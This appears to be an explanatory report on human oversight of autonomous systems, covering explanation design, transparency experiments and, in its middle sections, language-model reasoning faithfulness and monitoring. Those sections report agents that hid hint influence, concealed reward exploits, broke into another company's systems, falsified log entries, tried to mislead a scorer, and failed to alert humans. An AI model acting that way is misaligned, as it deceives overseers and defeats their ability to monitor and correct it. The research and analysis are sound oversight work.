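Participants could not tell from the robot's average reliability of 70% which recommendations to doubt. A keynote from Syracuse University (2026) lists techniques for detecting individual errors. Engineers can train one model to recognise when another has made a mistake, or run a second model on the same task and use its answers as clues to the first model's errors. The rescue station can keep the previous night's policy as its second model. A disagreement between the two policies would have triggered a warning on the first morning of the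 ferry lane. A week later, both would have had the same habit, so the warning would have stopped.

*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion that uses the first technique. Cognitive Shadow is a toolkit that learns how experts make a certain kind of decision and then recommends what they would probably do. It recently gained a meta-model, a second model that looks for patterns in the original model's errors. The meta-model scores each new situation from 0 to 1 for how likely the original model is to be right. The system may act by itself when the score is above a chosen threshold, and has less autonomy when the score is below it.

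Suppose the drones choose the right starting point in 80 of 100 alarms. The meta-model gives 70 alarms a high score, and the drones are right in 66 of them. It gives the other 30 a low score, and the drones are right in 14 of those. An operator who reviews only the 30 low-scoring alarms will see 16 of the 20 errors. If the meta-model instead gave every alarm a score of 0.8, its scores would be correct on average but useless for deciding which alarms to review.

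Schulze and colleagues have not yet tested the companion with operators. Their published results are a baseline from 35 people, mostly students, who worked without it. In each 12-minute scenario, participants sorted 30 simulated vessels in Arctic waters into friendly, uncertain or suspect by counting warning signs. Their classifications were correct about 81% of the time, and most of their mistakes underestimated the threat. In the three main scenarios, they recognised only 60% to 75% of the suspect vessels. Participants will see the companion's recommendations in the next phase, and its confidence in each recommendation in the phase after that.

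The researchers also collected these decisions to train Cognitive Shadow, and a model that imitates people who underrate threats may learn to underrate them too. In a simulation, the meta-model could detect this bias because the true identity of every vessel is recorded. The rescue station has only its records of finds, so a meta-model there would learn that the policy is usually right about the ferry lane.

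### Language models and sensors in the cockpit

Language models make it easy to reword a message for a busy reader, but the new wording may not match what drove the decision. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested a language model that guided pilots through cockpit tasks and adjusted its guidance to separate software estimates of the load on their memory, attention and perception. The adaptive system kept pilots at the best level of memory load more often than a checklist or a control condition that varied at random. It gave no such benefit for attention or perception. The language model consistently mixed up these two and had difficulty finding suitable guidance for either.

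In interviews, pilots emphasised that the system could give the right kind and amount of information at the right time. But a pilot who finds the guidance comfortable may check less of it. According to the study, future versions may have to guard against complacency, in which people start to trade accuracy for speed.

Aurora's project, FARSIGHT, adapts the timing and content of information to its urgency and to the pilot's spare capacity. The company has tried the interface in virtual reality and a desktop simulation but reports no results. One aim of the project is to let a single pilot supervise a larger team of uncrewed aircraft. If employers use the attention that a companion saves to give operators more aircraft, operators will have no more attention than before for understanding each one.

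### On the screen or in the briefing room

Endsley and Christopher Miller, another human factors researcher, disagree about when operators should learn how a system works. Endsley argues that earlier training becomes unreliable when a system keeps changing, so operators need more information on the display while the system is running. Schulze and colleagues cite her 2023 article for the view that good teamwork can reduce workload without loss of situation awareness if the system communicates its state, intent and limitations.

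In *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022) adopt Miller's 2021 argument that operators in action are too busy for explanations. A fast system may have to act before anyone can take in its reasons, and when workload is high, reading about the system takes attention away from the task. Busy operators also learn and remember little about how the system works, so their understanding has to come from training, briefings and reviews.

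Barber and colleagues applied this to software that helps the U.S. Air Force defend against small drones. In training, operators learn what the software is for and how it was designed. The briefing before a mission covers how it will handle that day's task and conditions, and the debriefing replays its behaviour so that operators can correct their mental models. During the mission itself, the screen can then show fairly little. For example, the software sometimes has authority to act against a drone by itself, which confuses operators who do not know when this is allowed. They could learn this beforehand and would then need only a brief notice when the software acts. The researchers proposed a way to measure what each phase contributes, but they had no results yet.

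For the rescue station, Miller's argument is stronger for anything engineers can find out overnight. After the morning replay of archived alarms, they can tell the operator about the ferry lane in a two-minute briefing. On the screen, the same information would compete for attention with six moving drones. But a briefing cannot cover a situation missing from the archive, or a policy that keeps learning during the shift. In those cases Endsley's display is the only source. Barber and colleagues expect more experienced operators to need less on the screen, which seems doubtful if the system has changed since they gained that experience.

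The two can also support each other. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* distinguishes explanations that a system produces while running from forensic analysis, which looks back over longer periods for causes that a snapshot would not show. It also says that a general account of a model's behaviour can provide context for explanations of single decisions. After a good briefing, an operator might need only a short explanation, such as "ferry lane first, daylight rule".

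### When an explanation is worth the delay

Even during a mission, the choice need not be the same every time. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*, treat explaining as one of the actions that software can plan. *Explanation for Human-on-the-loop*, on operators who supervise a system and intervene when its decisions look questionable, names two costs: explanations delay action, and the person may still judge badly. A simple version of the comparison is to explain only if

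(*q* − *p*) × *L* > *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the operator decides correctly without the explanation, *q* is the chance with it, *L* is the time lost to a wrong decision, and *d* is the delay while the operator reads.

Suppose the rescue operator makes the right decision about the ferry lane 60% of the time unaided and 75% of the time with an explanation, and a wrong decision wastes 20 minutes of searching. The explanation then saves an average of 0.15 × 20 = 3 minutes. The companion should show it if the operator can read it in one minute, but should hold it until the debriefing if the operator is handling a lost drone and would need four. An incomplete explanation can do harm. If the companion reports only that the drones estimate a better chance of a find, and this reassures the operator enough to lower their accuracy to 50%, the explanation adds an average of two minutes of wasted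 searching, plus the time spent reading it.

Li and colleagues do such calculations with probabilistic model checking, a technique that works out the probability of every outcome in a mathematical model. They use PRISM-games, a tool that handles models in which several parties make choices, such as a system and its operator. *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the approach to industrial plants. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) examines a related question, how to prepare people for a task before the system asks them to do it. If the rescue operator is told that a decision about the lane will be due in five minutes, they might have time to finish something else first.

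The weak point is estimating *p* and *q*, which requires testing operators with and without the explanation. The rescue station would have to run these tests for a policy that is a few hours old. It could use averages from earlier policies, but these would be least reliable after an unusual update, when the decision to explain matters most.

Sometimes a system can avoid explaining itself by doing what the operator expects. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017) describes planners that weigh the effort of communicating an explanation against the efficiency lost by choosing a more predictable plan. In MAHALO, a European project on software that resolves conflicts between aircraft, Linköping University and its partners similarly ask whether the software should solve problems as the individual controller would or explain its own solutions. If the drones estimate a 42% chance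 of an early find in the lane and 40% at the last known position, flying to the last known position, as the operator expects, gives up only two percentage points and needs no message. But the operator then won't know that the policy has started to favour the lane until an alarm where the gap is 20 points.

### A second system to understand

The main objection to cognitive companions is that a companion that learns also changes, so the operator has to understand it as well as the drones. If the screen shows less this morning than it did yesterday, the sea may be calmer, the drones' policy may have changed, or the companion may have revised its estimate of what the operator can handle.

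A companion can also hide important information when its software is working correctly. Under the rule that familiar behaviour needs less explanation, it would remove the ferry lane from the screen after a few weeks because the operator would be used to seeing the drones there, even if nobody had checked whether the pattern was sound. A companion that learns from operators' responses could be worse. If its training rewards quick decisions, it will come to favour the messages that operators accept fastest. It would show "Better chance of a find", which they can accept without thinking, rather than "most finds reported by ferry passengers", which invites a question and slows the decision. Operators would then become over-reliant, while their short response times would be mistaken for success.

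*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines how an assistant can fail its user. Its hypothetical example is software that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into an airport's schedule. The idea came from an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller under high workload missed a chance to bring it in sooner. The software's recommendation might keep changing, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. A controller who meets such failures repeatedly may start to ignore the software or follow it without understanding, especially under pressure, when a companion is supposed to help.

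A simple way to stop a display from flickering between two states is hysteresis, which means setting different thresholds for switching in each direction. For example, the companion might shorten its messages when estimated load rises above 0.7 and restore the full version only when load falls below 0.5. Larwood and colleagues also suggest warning operators when the software nears the limits of the conditions it was designed for, though they concede that those limits are hard to detect. They would monitor operators for unusual patterns of acceptance too. Someone should investigate, for example, if the rescue operator approves every plan within two seconds for a week.

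*Proactive self-adaptation and assurance of explainable Human–Machine Teaming* presents a further safeguard, AdaptEASE, a framework for agents that adjust their behaviour to the people they work with. A learned model picks the adjustment quickly enough to be useful, while a slower formal verification runs in parallel to check the choice and give the people responsible an assessment of it. Because this assessment can arrive after the adjustment has taken effect, it is better suited to revealing a recurring bad adjustment than to preventing the first one.

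Designers could instead let operators set the level of detail, as Barber and colleagues intend to do. Operators would then at least know why the display had changed. The researchers warn, however, that this control may make misplaced trust worse. An operator who trusts the drones too much has little reason to ask for more detail. The rescue station could limit the damage by always showing a few items, such as lost contact, low charge and any change in behaviour since the last shift, regardless of the operator's settings or what the companion has learned. It could also log every message the companion withheld and review the log at the debriefing, when the operator has time to ask about the ferry passengers.

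## Reasons that language-model agents give for their actions

The drones' policy outputs only the next place to fly to, so engineers have to work out its reasons from outside. An agent built on a language model usually writes out some reasoning before it acts. Suppose the rescue station lets such an agent plan its searches. The agent reads the alarm, the weather and the search records, writes a page of reasoning, and sends orders to the drones. In the ferry-lane example, the page might contain the line "The ebb runs towards the lane, so start there." The operator gets this reason without having to ask for it, and nobody has to fit a surrogate model.

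A model's **chain of thought** is the text it writes step by step before its answer or action. Developers first adopted it because it improved the answers. They now use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" that write long chains, try different strategies and correct their own mistakes. But developers use this training mainly to improve the answers, and a chain can help a model reach a good answer without accurately describing what produced that answer. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn that a fluent rationale may make people more willing to accept a recommendation even when the rationale does not faithfully identify the basis for it.

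Agents also write far more than an operator can read. A million tokens (the pieces of words in which developers measure text) is roughly 750,000 English words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Operators therefore depend on summaries of the agent's reasoning, and that reasoning may itself not reflect why the agent acted.

### Planting a hint

Researchers cannot simply look up what caused a model's answer, so they plant a cause they know about. At the rescue station, engineers could give the agent 100 archived alarms, then give it the same alarms with a note in the file that reads "duty officer favours the ferry lane". If the agent changes its plan to the lane only when the note is there, the note probably caused the change. The engineers then check whether the written reasoning admits this:

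faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose reasoning admits the hint's influence) / (all answers the hint changed)

If the note changes 40 plans and the reasoning for 10 of them mentions the note's influence, the rate is 25%. The other 60 alarms don't count, because the note had no visible effect on the plans for them. Some plans might also have changed by chance, so the engineers should run the alarms without the note more than once.

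Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this test to two models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports their results and extends the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user or information obtained unethically. Young asked each model 498 questions with and without hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them.

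| Test | Share of changed answers whose reasoning admitted the hint |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025 study) | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025 study) | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, lowest of the 12 (2026) | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, highest of the 12 (2026) | 89.9% |
| All 12 models, hints appealing to consistency (2026) | 35.5% |
| All 12 models, answers suggested by the user (2026) | 53.9% |

The rate varied widely among the 12 models, so an operator cannot assume that one model's rate applies to another. Model size is also a poor guide to the rate, since model family and training method predicted it better.

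The last row matters most in a control room. If an operator types "I'd look near the ferry lane" and the agent replies with a plan to start there because of the tide, the operator will probably take this as independent support, although the agent may have chosen the lane only because the operator mentioned it. In nearly half of the cases where a suggestion influenced the agent in this way, its reasoning did not mention the influence.

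Operators may also see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, operators who see only the answer miss much of what the chain would have shown them.

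These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as an admission. For example, a chain might contain both a mention of the note and a claim to ignore it. In earlier work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three ways of classifying them gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For answers suggested by the user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

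According to Young's summary, the 2025 study also found that when reinforcement learning taught models to score well by using hints, their reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time. Such an exploit of the objective is one of the patterns an operator most needs to know about, and the written reasons were almost useless for finding it here.

Planted hints are artificial, and an agent at work may never encounter one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers yes to both "Is the lane closer than the harbour?" and "Is the harbour closer than the lane?", and gives plausible reasons each time, at least one set of reasons did not determine the answer. Models trained to reason did better on these tests but were not entirely faithful.

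In another test, Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young describes, cut chains short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need those steps. How much the answer depended on the chain varied considerably between tasks, so engineers at the station would have to run the test on search planning itself.

### Reasoning that is flawed but still useful

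An agent's chain of thought can misstate the reason for an action and still alert the operator to the action. If the agent writes that it will cross a closed firing range "to save battery", the stated reason may be false, but the operator learns of the planned crossing in time to intervene. **Monitorability** is the degree to which a person or a program can detect behaviour that matters, such as a breach of the rules, from what a model writes and does. It differs from faithfulness because a chain of thought can be accurate in what it includes and still omit a fact the supervisor needs.

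There is evidence that chains of thought are worth reading even when they are imperfect. METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating on tasks and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

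Chain of thought may not remain a useful source of this information. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called it a valuable but "fragile" way to watch over agents. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's system card, a longer technical document, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

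OpenAI added that its findings came largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and its other tests indicated that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. That comparison is hard to interpret because, if the flags depend partly on written reasoning and the reasoning now reveals less, Astra could receive fewer flags without behaving better.

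OpenAI still monitors chains of thought. It regards training the model to behave well as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, and it wants to develop checks that do not rely on the chain of thought. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use of Astra pages people who can stop the work.

A second check helps most when it catches the plans that the first one misses. Suppose a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning detects 80% of dangerous plans and a separate check on the orders to the drones detects 50%. If their failures are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the plans. If the reasoning becomes less revealing and the monitor detects only 60%, both miss 20%, which is still far fewer than the 50% that the check on orders would miss alone. The second check adds little, however, if both fail on the same plans,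 as could happen if the check on orders relied on the agent's own description of them.

Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent for other companies, which could lead to models with completely opaque reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

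### Condensing more text than anyone can read

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had been unaware of the attack. OpenAI later invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers the week from 7 to 13 July.

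The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. Many ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which often divided it among further agents. Some agents answered the same question about every transcript and counted the answers. Others picked out episodes and wrote accounts of them, which the investigators checked against the original transcripts where they could. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, which was too long to check properly.

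Each level of summary is another chance to lose something. If an important detail has an 80% chance of surviving each level, it has only a 51% chance of surviving three, since 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. The METR investigation gives examples of what else can go wrong:

- One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- Another reported differences between two data sets that did not exist.
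- A third described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A further agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first account might have *overstated* the problem.

METR found that the analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR thought the model's summaries might be too charitable. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

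Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, while looser definitions gave about 50%. An operator who receives only one of these figures cannot see how much it depends on the definition.

The records were also incomplete. METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsified entries it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

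At the rescue station, a summary of the planning agent's overnight activity could link each claim to the passage of the record it is based on, so that the operator can check a few at random. It would also help to have a different model write the summary. Neither measure would reveal an episode missing from the summary, so someone should also read a few randomly chosen stretches of the original record.

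### Reconstructing a motive after the event

The Decoder reported OpenAI's account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to their test. But METR later concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the program that scored the test worked. It based this conclusion on the transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and the impressions of nine OpenAI researchers.

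In METR's account, OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that the test's developers had unintentionally made impossible. The agents soon had a way to produce the expected answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They therefore valued information about the scorer more than further answers, and about 700 agents joined the attack partly to find it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. A supervisor who knew the instructions and the real scoring rule would have had little chance of predicting behaviour based on a check that did not exist.

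The investigators had analysis agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, to find out how common this motive was. The analysis agents could give each agent several labels, and they labelled 97 as expressing interest in the scorer and 89 as expressing interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When they had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail and considered the two motives hard to separate in many cases.

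The 97 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and the 60 is weaker still. The messages give the conclusion some independent support. By 10 July, before the main attack, most of them were already about ways to mislead the scorer, so the agents showed this interest in what they did together as well as in their private reasoning. METR also observed that agents who wanted to alter records of their actions showed no interest in altering their chains of thought. This makes it less likely that the agents deliberately falsified their reasons, but an agent can leave an influence out of its chain of thought without intending to deceive.

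Training may have been one such influence. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they followed requests from strangers, even if none of them wrote this down as a reason. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators also had no access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not run tests such as telling fresh copies in a closed simulation that no such check existed, to see whether the copies behaved differently. METR said it was less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

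The chains of thought would still have been useful to anyone who read them in time. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Supervisors therefore cannot count on an agent to report a problem to them, even when it has plainly described that problem in its reasoning.

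### Looking behind the written reason

A more direct check is to compare what a model writes with what is active inside it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

A language model processes text in layers. At layer ℓ and position *t* in the text, its state is a long list of numbers, *h*_ℓ,t. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in that state would alter the final layer's state at the same position and at later ones, *t*′. They average the result over positions and over 1,000 varied texts:

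*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t]

The average matters because a single text would mix the model's general tendency to mention a concept with how that text uses it. To read a state, they multiply it by *J*_ℓ and apply the model's own last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form the list. In effect, each token has a direction inside the model, much like the concept vectors from AlphaZero, except that here each direction is already labelled by its token.

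When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it wrote only the numbers, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted. In staged evaluations, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". In a model the researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

Interventions suggest that these words reflect representations that affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers suppressed the representations that the lens reads, the model struggled with complex reasoning but still wrote fluently and, according to Anthropic's plain-language account, could recall simple facts. Removing the signs that a model had recognised an evaluation could cause bad behaviour that it had not shown before. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

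Engineers at the rescue station could use the lens to check the planning agent's written explanation on the morning of the ferry lane. If the explanation mentions only the tide while the lens shows "passengers" and "reports", they have reason to question it. They could then suppress the direction for "passengers" and see whether the plan changes.

The words alone would not show whether the agent relies on passengers' reports, because "passengers" could also appear if the agent had considered the reports and discounted them. The basic method also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and "ferry lane" may not. Gurnee and colleagues describe the method as approximate and incomplete, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers.

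An absence of suspicious words proves even less, because most of what a model represents lies outside the part that the lens reads. A habit learned from biased records could affect a plan without taking a form that the model is ready to put into words. Sparse autoencoders may detect some of what the lens misses, but someone still has to interpret their features.

The method also needs access to the model's internal states, which a station that rents its agent from a supplier would not normally have. And it multiplies the amount to read, because a model with 50 layers would produce 50 million lists of words for a transcript of one million tokens. Engineers could use it to study one disputed alarm before the next debriefing, but the operator could not use it to follow a whole shift.

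## Whether explanations make operators better supervisors

Engineers may confirm that an explanation is faithful, so that the planning agent did choose the lane because of earlier finds there, and still not know whether reading it helps the operator decide when to call the drones back. Researchers test this by giving people a supervisory task with different amounts of explanation and comparing their performance. The results depend a great deal on what the researchers measure.

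### What counts as better supervision

Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, sort evaluations by whether they assess the model, the person or the joint performance of the task. For a supervisor, the joint task mostly comes down to accepting or rejecting what the system proposes:

| | System is right | System is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance |
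| Operator rejects | Under-reliance | Correct rejection |

Researchers need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong plans, because the total number of correct decisions can rise even as operators catch fewer wrong plans. Suppose the drones choose the right starting point in 80 of 100 alarms. Without an explanation, the operator accepts 60 of the 80 right plans and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, making 70 correct decisions. With a reassuring explanation, the operator accepts 72 of the right plans but rejects only 2 of the wrong ones, making 74 correct decisions. The operator now accepts 90% of plans whether they are right or wrong, and so no longer works as a check on the drones.

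A simple way to detect this is to subtract one acceptance rate from the other:

discrimination = (share of right plans accepted) − (share of wrong plans accepted)

In the example, the difference between the two rates falls from 75 − 50 = 25 percentage points to zero. An explanation that informs widens this difference, while one that only persuades raises both rates.

Researchers also measure what operators know. They may ask people to predict the system's next action, which tests their mental model, or pause the task to ask questions that test their situation awareness. Questionnaires on workload, trust and satisfaction record how people feel, which matters because an operator who dislikes a display may stop using it. But feeling informed is not evidence of understanding. In the comparison of explanations in Ms. Pacman, people's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their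 accuracy.

Operators can supervise software better with a display they rate as less usable. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while software recommended changes of route. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. People who saw just the reason accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than either of the other groups, yet they rated their display the least usable and tended to trust the software least.

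### Two plans and a wrong recommendation

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), by Mercado and colleagues, is the experiment researchers most often cite in favour of transparency. Participants played an operator directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative, and the participant chose between them. Beforehand, participants received messages about the vehicles, patrols and the commander's wishes, only some of which were relevant. In three of every eight missions, information of this kind made the agent's recommendation wrong.

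Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display for each block. The simplest display showed the basic plan. A more detailed display added a text box and a wheel with wedges of different sizes to show the agent's reasoning, such as how speed and sensor coverage had influenced the choice. The fullest display also marked uncertainty with faint wedges and notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

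Reports of the results usually give four figures. Adding the reasoning raised correct acceptance by 11% and correct rejection by 12%, and adding uncertainty raised them by a further 2% and 14%. These could be percentage points or relative increases, which would make a considerable difference. Bhaskara gives the underlying rates for the two fuller displays, and they settle the matter for the last step. Correct rejection rose from 67% to 81%, which is 14 points but a relative increase of 21%. If the first step uses the same unit, the rates for the basic display follow by subtraction:

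| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 31 points |
| With reasoning | 87% | 67% | 54 points |
| With reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 70 points |

The two-point rise in correct acceptance was not significant, but people became better at telling right plans from wrong ones, not just more willing to agree. Neither workload nor response time went up. Trust in the agent's decisions was higher with the fullest display than with the basic one, even though people rejected more of its wrong recommendations.

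The experiment provides only limited evidence about the ferry lane. The agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the information supporting them was always accurate. Participants had to notice that a true account of the agent's reasoning omitted something from a message they had just received. The rescue operator may also read an accurate explanation, "many earlier finds nearby", but receives no message explaining that ferry passengers made most of those reports.

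### When more information stops helping

Other experiments also found that reasons help, but their results differ on the effect of adding further information. In the convoy experiment, adding the age of the report removed the benefit of giving the reason. Wright and colleagues thought the extra item created ambiguity, since participants had to work out for themselves whether an hour-old report of fog still mattered. In an earlier experiment by the same team, participants chose routes for a group of soldiers and a robot. They used less fuel when the software gave its reasoning, but fuel use rose again when it also forecast how each route would affect supplies. The displays made no significant difference to battery use.

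Selkowitz and colleagues tested situation awareness in a simulation of the small squad robot. Showing predicted outcomes improved people's answers about the robot's reasoning and about what would happen next. When the display also showed uncertainty, scores were no longer significantly better than with the simpler displays, whereas in the other experiment showing uncertainty brought the largest gain in rejecting wrong plans. The two teams measured different things, so these results do not strictly contradict each other. Participants in the other experiment had to decide whether to accept a plan, and a note about fog could help them find a reason to reject it. Those in Selkowitz's simulation only had to watch the robot and look out for a target.

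Bhaskara found five such studies and concluded that showing people the agent's reasoning generally improves performance, but that adding further information does not reliably improve it. Only one of the five measured situation awareness, and none tested whether participants' mental models had improved. In 2017 there was therefore very little direct evidence for the usual explanation of why transparency works, which is that it gives people a better mental model and so leads to better decisions.

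Later reviews covered more studies. The National Academies committee cites a 2022 review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues, which found significant support for the view that transparency counters the problems of being out of the loop. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched broadly for controlled experiments in safety-critical fields and included 17. The two reviews probably share many of the same experiments, so the second favourable review adds little independent support to the first.

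In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi argued that narrative reviews had shortcomings and that the field needed a statistical review. A meta-analysis converts each study's result to a common unit and averages the results, giving more weight to more precise studies. In one analysis, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies of task performance and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

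An average benefit that is not statistically significant does not show that transparency does nothing. Suppose ten equally precise studies show an average gain of 0.3 standard deviations, but their results vary from study to study with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average is 0.5/√10 ≈ 0.16, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.66. The true average could be a substantial benefit or none at all. When displays differ as much as a wheel of wedges and the age of a fog report, an average may also be of little use to a designer who has to choose one of them.

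### The Army's target of 25%

A US Army research programme aimed to demonstrate, by the end of the 2019 financial year, a 25% increase in how well crews understood the actions, intentions, goals and general reasoning of unmanned vehicles. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright, 2020) describes the approach.

They defined a crew as the people operating one manned combat vehicle and the two robotic vehicles it controls, and built a laboratory with 14 crew stations to simulate two such crews. The stations ran the same control software as the vehicles the Army was testing. The team planned four additions to that software:

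- a route planner that shows its reasoning, with a display for comparing routes;
- sounds and vibrations that direct a crew member's attention;
- a system that turns laser measurements of the surroundings into touch signals;
- guides that help the vehicles keep formation.

Crews would use each addition in simulated fields, suburbs and city streets, and the researchers would compare their performance with that of crews using the unmodified software.

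This was a more realistic plan than most laboratory studies, and the definitions were demanding. "General reasoning", for example, included the limits of the vehicle's algorithms. But the technical note covers only the project's scientific basis, facilities, goals and metrics, so the 25% is a target, not a result. The target is also awkward because it is relative. A crew that answers 40% of questions about the vehicles correctly needs to reach 50%, but a crew that already answers more than 80% correctly cannot improve by a quarter. Some of the additions, such as the touch signals, mainly give crews information about their surroundings, so they could make a crew more effective without improving its understanding of why a robotic vehicle turned left.

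### Explanations that persuade without informing

The National Academies committee cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust, at the risk of over-reliance. In some of these studies, trust rose even though the explanations gave people no meaningful new information.

In Lee and See's model of trust, which the committee uses, people may trust a system because dealing with it feels safe and pleasant, because it behaves like something they already trust, or because they have followed its reasoning. An explanation can build trust in any of these ways. Software that talks like a pilot may earn the trust people give to pilots, whatever it says. Only trust based on following the reasoning depends on whether the reasoning is sound, and it takes the most time and effort, so an operator under pressure will tend to rely on the other two kinds.

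At the rescue station, the explanation "Elevated probability of detection in sector 4, consistent with drift" sounds like something an experienced coordinator would say. If the operator already knows the drones have flown there, it adds only the suggestion that someone has considered the currents. "Went there because 61 of the last 90 finds were there" sounds less expert, but it gives the operator a number to question.

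A good record can also make operators complacent. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, explain that this sometimes happens because highly reliable automation has worked properly for a long time before its first failure. Similarly, an operator who has read fifty sensible explanations about wind and battery charge has little reason to study the next one.

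### More control without more understanding

If people skim explanations, one remedy is to let them change the inputs and see what happens. The evidence on these interactive explanations is mixed and hard to interpret, partly because they often contain more information than the static ones researchers compare them with.

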